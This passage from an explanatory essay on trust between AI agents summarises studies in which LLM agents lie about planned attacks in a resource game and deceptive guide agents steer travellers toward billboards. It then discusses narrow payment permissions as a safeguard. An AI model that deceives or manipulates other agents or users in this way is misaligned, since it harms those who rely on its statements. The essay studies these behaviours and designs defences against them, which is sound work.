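| Share of evil players who let an early mission succeed | Chance that the player is evil after a success |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 36% | 19% |
| 75% | 33% |

If most evil players are patient, a successful mission barely reduces suspicion. A group of models that learned to trust early success against less capable opponents would therefore be too trusting against better ones.

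#### A record of truthfulness in a sustainability game

In another experiment, agents did receive a record of each other's conduct, but no instruction on how to use it (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026, *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*). The researchers had 20 agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5-mini compete for up to 40 turns. Each agent could build industry, cleaner industry or military strength, and could attack its neighbours to take their industry. Industry and military strength used up a shared environment, and everyone lost if it ran out. The researchers falsely told the agents that cleaner industry would restore the environment, when it could only slow the damage.

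Before each turn, agents could tell their neighbours whom they planned to attack. Some then did something else, even when nobody had told them they were allowed to lie. In half the conditions with announcements, each agent also saw how often each neighbour's announcements had matched its actions.

| | No record of truthfulness | Record of truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the environment ran out | 13% | 0% |
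| Environment left at the end, agents not told they may lie | 40% | 54% |
| Environment left at the end, agents told they may lie | 46% | 61% |
| Agents surviving, not told they may lie | 26% | 32% |
| Agents surviving, told they may lie | 40% | 47% |

The group used up less of the environment when agents could see the records, but the number of attacks barely changed. Greater honesty alone can't explain the benefit, because telling agents they were allowed to lie improved the same results by a similar amount. The reported percentages would fit 30 runs with records and 30 without. If so, the first row compares four collapses with none, and that difference could be chance.

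The records in this game were also unusually reliable. The simulation compared every announcement with what the agent did next, so nobody could submit a false rating or return under a new name. The result shows that models can make some use of accurate records without a formula, but it doesn't show that they would handle the faked ratings of a real market.

#### Deceptive guides in a simulated New York

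Models are more vulnerable when they don't know who another agent is or what it has done before. In *CONSCIENTIA*, Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) simulated a simplified New York with 150 travellers and 100 deceptive guides. The travellers tried to reach their destinations without passing certain billboards, while the guides tried to talk them into routes that passed one. Both groups started with the same small model, Qwen3-4B, and a traveller couldn't tell whether advice came from a guide or another traveller.

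The researchers then trained both groups ten times, each time on examples of good and bad conduct from the latest simulation. The share of travellers who reached their destination rose from 46.0% to 57.3% in the tenth round. The share who passed a billboard was lowest in the eighth round, at 70.7%, so the safest travellers were not the most successful.

The travellers rejected more than 90% of the guides' suggestions to go straight to a billboard, yet most travellers still ended up at one. Repetition alone could explain this. If each suggestion has a 10% chance of working, a traveller who hears 12 has a 72% chance of following at least one. Sinha and colleagues point instead to delayed and indirect influence, in which a traveller refuses the first suggestion but later ends up at a billboard. The figures also count every visit to a billboard, so some travellers may have passed one without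 any influence from a guide.

Training did make the travellers more willing to take good advice from each other, and they still rejected most of the guides' direct suggestions. Judging who had been misled was difficult even afterwards. Three other language models read the travellers' histories and largely agreed on how purposefully a traveller had moved (0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but they often disagreed on how well it had resisted manipulation (0.20). A trust score based on one model's judgment of such histories would therefore be unreliable.

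### Slow agents and narrow permissions

Developers may object that fixed rules make agents slow and uncooperative. An honest partner that has to wait for a person to approve every unusual request may switch to somebody less cautious. NIST expects a newly installed system to refuse some legitimate requests until administrators have adjusted its settings. Anthropic also treats excessive caution as a real drawback and writes that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'".

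This objection is strong against an agent that treats every partner as a suspect, but permissions can be narrow without being hostile. In one of NIST's examples, two organisations work on a project that uses a database belonging to one of them, and the owner gives the partner's staff accounts that open only the data they need. In another, visitors to a company's conference centre can use the internet but can't reach the company's own systems, and perhaps can't even detect them. The company can give visitors the access they need without judging whether they are trustworthy.

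An agent with narrow permissions can also act quickly. Suppose an agent makes 200 payments a month, 20 of them above $500, and must ask its owner before making any payment above that limit. If each question takes $5 of the owner's time, these questions cost $100 a month, compared with $1,000 for asking about every payment. The other 180 payments go through at once, including those to newcomers. The agent also needs a limit on its total payments.

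The agent can be polite and honest within these limits. Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate toward the other side in a negotiation without representing that side's interests. For the $800 request, the agent could tell its partner that it can pay $500 now and has asked its user about the rest. This lets an honest partner know what is happening and how long it may take. Pressing the agent further won't help a dishonest partner unless it can also persuade the user.

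Somebody has to design the permissions, however, and NIST admits that special accounts for each partner can quickly become difficult to manage. As business needs change, an owner can raise the limit for a partner with a good record, preferably before the partner asks for a particular payment, when there is less pressure to agree. A patient deceiver could also build a good record, so the new limit has to be an amount the owner can afford to lose.

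Permissions help least when the other agent supplies only information. The guides in the New York simulation could only talk to the travellers. A traveller who refused to obey any of them could still have gone the wrong way by believing one. An agent in that position has to check the advice, for example against a map or a second source that the adviser doesn't control.
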